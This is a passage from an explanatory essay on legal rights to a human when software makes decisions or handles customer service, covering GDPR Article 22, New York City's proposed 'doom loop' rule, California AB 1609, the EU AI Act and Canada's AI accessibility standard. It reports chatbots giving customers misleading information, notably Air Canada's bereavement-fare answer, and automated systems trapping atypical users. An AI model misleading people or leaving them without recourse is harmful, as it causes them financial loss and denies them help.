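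Operators also rarely bear the full cost of an error. Suppose a benefits office spends £6 on a review and £12 on correcting a wrong refusal, which costs the claimant another £288. If the office counts only its own costs, it should let the software decide whenever the software is more than 50% confident, but if it also counts the claimant's, the threshold rises to 98%. Michigan eventually bore some of the cost of its errors. It had to refund more than $20.8 million, and it later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which, according to the news site Bridge Michigan, was designed to run without human oversight.

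An office can set different confidence thresholds for different outcomes, since a 98% threshold for every decision might send most cases to staff, which few offices could afford. It could let software approve claims at a fairly low confidence and require a person to confirm any decision that stops someone's money or accuses them of fraud. Some ineligible people would then get paid, and the office would have to weigh that loss against the staff time it saved.

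## Legal rights to a human and Canada's accessibility standard for AI

An operator that decides for itself when to pass a case to staff tends to count only its own costs. Lawmakers have begun to limit that choice. Customer service laws mostly help people who cannot get past a machine, while data protection law helps people about whom a machine has made a serious decision. On 5 December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

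| Measure | Who must offer a person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Anyone who makes significant decisions by software alone | In force since 2018 |
| Aviation law of 2024 (US) | Airlines, at all hours | In force |
| Food delivery law (California) | Delivery platforms, when automation fails | In force since January 2026 |
| Distance selling of financial services (EU) | Online sellers, before the contract | Applies since June 2026 |
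| Customer service law (Spain) | Large firms and basic services | In force, but firms have until late December 2026 to adapt |
| AB 1609 (California) | Firms with revenue above $500 million | Not in force |
| Customer service rule (New York City) | Businesses that use automated service | Proposed; comments close on 18 December |
| AI Act, human oversight (EU) | Users of high-risk AI | Applies from December 2027 |

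### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against what it calls "doom loops", in which a customer keeps going through the same useless menus. According to Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, the city could be the first place in the United States to protect customers from them.

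Businesses would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. It would become a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to irrelevant menus or give them wrong answers. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that the rule also covers old phone menus, because it defines an automated system by whether a person is doing the talking. A menu with no option for an atypical user's problem can trap them as easily as a chatbot can.

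If a business offers no way to reach a person, the city presumes that it is breaking the rule, but the business can try to prove otherwise. The expected route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can instead offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address, the hours when staff work, or a way to leave a message and get a callback within a stated time.

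One public comment on the proposal came from a pharmacy customer who had spent more than four minutes shouting at an automated phone system to leave a message about a prescription. The customer wanted only a voicemail inbox, which would count as one of the seven alternatives. But the business chooses which alternative to offer, and its choice may not help an atypical user. A phone number is little use to someone with severe dysarthria, and a web form would not have helped the 84-year-old in Alaska who was locked out of the Social Security website.

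The proposal would also make businesses record how many contacts the system resolved without a transfer, and how many came from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours, according to Brinsa's site Chatbots Behaving Badly. A firm with few transfers but many returning customers would have some trouble claiming that its software worked. The records would not show whether the person who eventually answered fixed the problem.

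New York City's proposed rule covers trade, so it would not apply to a benefits office. It is not yet in force, though the city's separate rule on cancelling subscriptions is. The proposal was open for comment until 18 December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

### Other American laws and bills

Several American states, including Maine and Utah, require some disclosure that a customer is talking to a machine. Disclosure does little to help someone whose request the machine cannot handle. California's food delivery law goes further by requiring platforms to let customers contact a person when the automated system cannot solve their problem.

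California legislators have also considered a much broader duty. California Assembly's *AB 1609* (2026) analyses a bill that, as amended in April, covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use a customer service chatbot. When a customer asks for a person during a ten-hour business day, the business would have to make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes. The customer would choose between phone, text and email, and could make an appointment instead of waiting. Public prosecutors could seek penalties of up to $10,000. Bills of this kind normally take effect in the January after they pass, so this one could not be in force in 2026.

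In the United States, the 2024 federal aviation law requires airlines to give customers access to live agents 24 hours a day by phone, chat or text. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced a plan that year to let bank customers reach a person by pressing one button, but it never became a rule. In 2025, senators from both parties introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. It would require businesses to disclose their use of AI and to transfer callers who ask to a person in the United States. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

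### Spain and the European rules on financial services

Spain's Law 10/2025 applies to large companies and to suppliers of any size that provide basic services such as energy, water, telecoms and banking. Companies must connect customers to a person when they ask for one and may not rely on automated answers alone. They must also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. The law took effect at the end of December 2025 and gave companies 12 months to adapt, so there is little enforcement to judge it by.

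EU law has a narrower right for financial products. Since June 2026, people buying them online can ask for a person before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. Since 20 November, lenders that assess consumers by automated means must let them request human intervention, explain their circumstances and ask for a review. This second right would suit borrowers with unusual income because it lets them add facts that the application form had no room for.

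### Article 22 and the Court of Justice

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects people's interests. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

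The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the German court had found lenders did. If the court had ruled the other way, neither firm would have owed the applicant the protections of Article 22.

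The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This matters for people who don't know that software decided their case.

In February 2025 the court ruled on how firms must explain automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said the customer was entitled to know how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their personal data to reach the result, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be an adequate explanation. It suggested that a firm might explain how different data would have changed the outcome.

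For Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit, a good explanation of this kind would be "if your employer had paid you one day later, your award would have been about £297 higher", which shows the fault at once. But an explanation covers only the facts that the software used, so it would not have told an Arkansas care recipient that the formula ignored diabetes unless somebody thought to ask about it.

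Article 22 gives less protection to people stuck with a chatbot. An irrelevant answer about a refund is not usually a decision with significant effects, so a customer who keeps getting such answers generally has no claim under the article.

In the UK, a 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. HMRC's staff formally made each decision to suspend Child Benefit, but a parent could argue that a clerk who had little besides a travel record was not meaningfully involved. That argument might not succeed.

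### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on organisations that build or use high-risk systems, including AI that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits and AI that scores people's credit. Builders must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice when they are relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

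Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's amendments delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk category, so it is unlikely to be of much use before those dates. The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system has applied since August 2026.

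The EU AI Act also leaves out many of the systems that have harmed atypical users. An ordinary customer service chatbot is not high-risk. Software that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act, so the Act would probably not cover something like Robodebt's averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR, the older law, is more useful in such cases because it covers both fixed rules and trained models.

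### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

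Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the discount within days and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to report this so that the airline could correct it. The airline still refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt declined.

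The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. To win, Moffatt had to show that:

- the airline owed a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it had made the statement carelessly
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- this had caused a loss

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

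In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees, because its chatbot had given him wrong information. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning seems sound, because a firm that could disown its chatbot's statements would profit from the wrong ones.

This kind of liability helps someone with a rare problem only when the chatbot gives false information, the customer acts on it and the resulting loss can be measured in money. It doesn't help when a chatbot replies "I didn't understand that" six times, or when it correctly describes the standard policy to a customer who needs an exception, because neither reply is false.

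The financial pressure on firms is also weak. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers about an uncommon fare, and each loses C$650. If 2% of them go to a tribunal and each wins C$812, the firm pays C$16,240, or 2.5% of the C$650,000 its customers lost. The firm might still fix the error to avoid bad publicity. It might also restrict the chatbot to common questions, which would help only if staff handled the rest.

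### Canada's accessibility standard for AI

A standard can apply before anyone buys or switches on a system, whereas liability applies after the harm. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body set up under the Accessible Canada Act of 2019, published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2) in 2025. Treviranus's committee wrote it, and it reflects her argument that averages serve outliers badly. The standard is voluntary unless the government adopts it in regulations or a buyer writes it into a contract.

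The standard covers disabled people both as users of AI and as people about whom it makes decisions. It expects organisations to involve them from deciding whether to use AI through to monitoring a running system. Buyers should require accessibility and fair treatment, and check that a product meets those requirements. Builders should assess accuracy for disabled people separately and look at the combined effect of many small decisions over time. Organisations should also keep a public record of harms and contested decisions, and stop using a system that no longer treats disabled people fairly.

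Canada's accessibility standard for AI also covers the right to a human decision, and more carefully than most laws do. Under the standard, people affected by an AI decision should be able to have it made instead by a human who knows about disabled people's needs in the field concerned. Organisations that replace staff with AI should keep people with this expertise. Arkansas would have struggled to comply, because its senior officials could not explain their own formula.

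Separate accuracy figures are valuable, but a single figure for all disabled people can hide failures for some of them, just as a single figure for all users can. For example, a phone agent might handle 97% of requests correctly for most disabled testers but only 50% for the few with severe speech impairments. Reporting the lowest accuracy among the groups would reveal this failure.

That lowest figure is imprecise when groups are small, but even 10 correct results in 20 test calls would be clearly worse than 97%. Testing atypical users is therefore most useful for finding serious failures. A vendor could start with people whose speech, equipment or circumstances are very unusual before paying for thousands of ordinary test calls. If the vendor tests many groups, a bad result may still be due to chance, so it should lead to more testing before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

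The standard covers disability, so it would not help someone with an unusual payday. Canada's federal departments must also follow a 2019 directive on automated decisions, which requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact on people is highest, whether or not those affected belong to a protected group.

### Cost and longer queues

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that AB 1609 would raise costs and impose arbitrary limits on hold times. They said that new employees, language barriers and callers who are unsure how to explain their problem all make calls longer. The objection is serious because such callers are often atypical users. A 15-minute target could get them an answer sooner, but it could also push staff to hurry and leave them less time to explain.

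Queues are also very sensitive to extra calls when staff are already busy. Take a call centre where each call lasts six minutes on average, calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up. The standard formula for such queues gives these waits:

| Calls per hour | Staff | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 20 | 46 seconds |
| 187 | 20 | 3 minutes 11 seconds |
| 187 | 22 | 40 seconds |

If a new right to speak to a person increases calls by 10%, the average wait roughly quadruples for everyone. Adding two staff would reduce the wait to below its original level and, at $20 an hour each, add about 21 cents to the cost of each call, before overheads. The objection therefore holds if firms add no staff, but most large firms can afford to handle 10% more calls. The cost would be much higher if most customers who now use the software asked for a person, and the California analysis cites an Ipsos paper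 in which 88% of respondents said they preferred one. Callbacks and appointments, which the California bill and the New York rule both allow, spread the extra calls over quieter hours.

### Staff with no power and rights that few people use

Reaching a person helps little if that person can only repeat what the software said. The employee who dealt with Moffatt's screenshot agreed that the chatbot was wrong, but the airline still refused the refund. New York's proposal doesn't address this, because a business complies once it offers a proper route to a person.

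European law handles this better, at least for serious decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was not much more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated. The AI Act's requirement that reviewers have competence and authority will also count against symbolic review. Neither law helps when reviewers have no way of getting the facts, which was the main problem in Michigan.

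Rights that people have to claim also tend to benefit those who persist. Moffatt saved a screenshot and pursued C$650 for 15 months. In Arkansas, roughly 4,000 people lost hours of care, and at one point before the ruling only 196 had appealed. People who are ill, or who find phone calls and forms difficult, are probably among those who give up.

Regulators can partly make up for this by acting without waiting for each victim to come forward. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because its software had refused credit cards to people with good credit and the company had not properly explained the refusals when they asked. New York's consumer department has sued CarGurus, a car shopping site, partly over a chatbot that it says misled customers. The department has gained money and staff under its current commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t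 Try This in New York City* (2026).

Mayor Zohran Mamdani also plans a bill, the POWER Act, that would let consumers and nonprofits sue businesses directly. Nonprofits' right to sue may matter more to atypical users, because a charity that hears the same complaint from 30 clients could bring a case that none of them would have brought alone.
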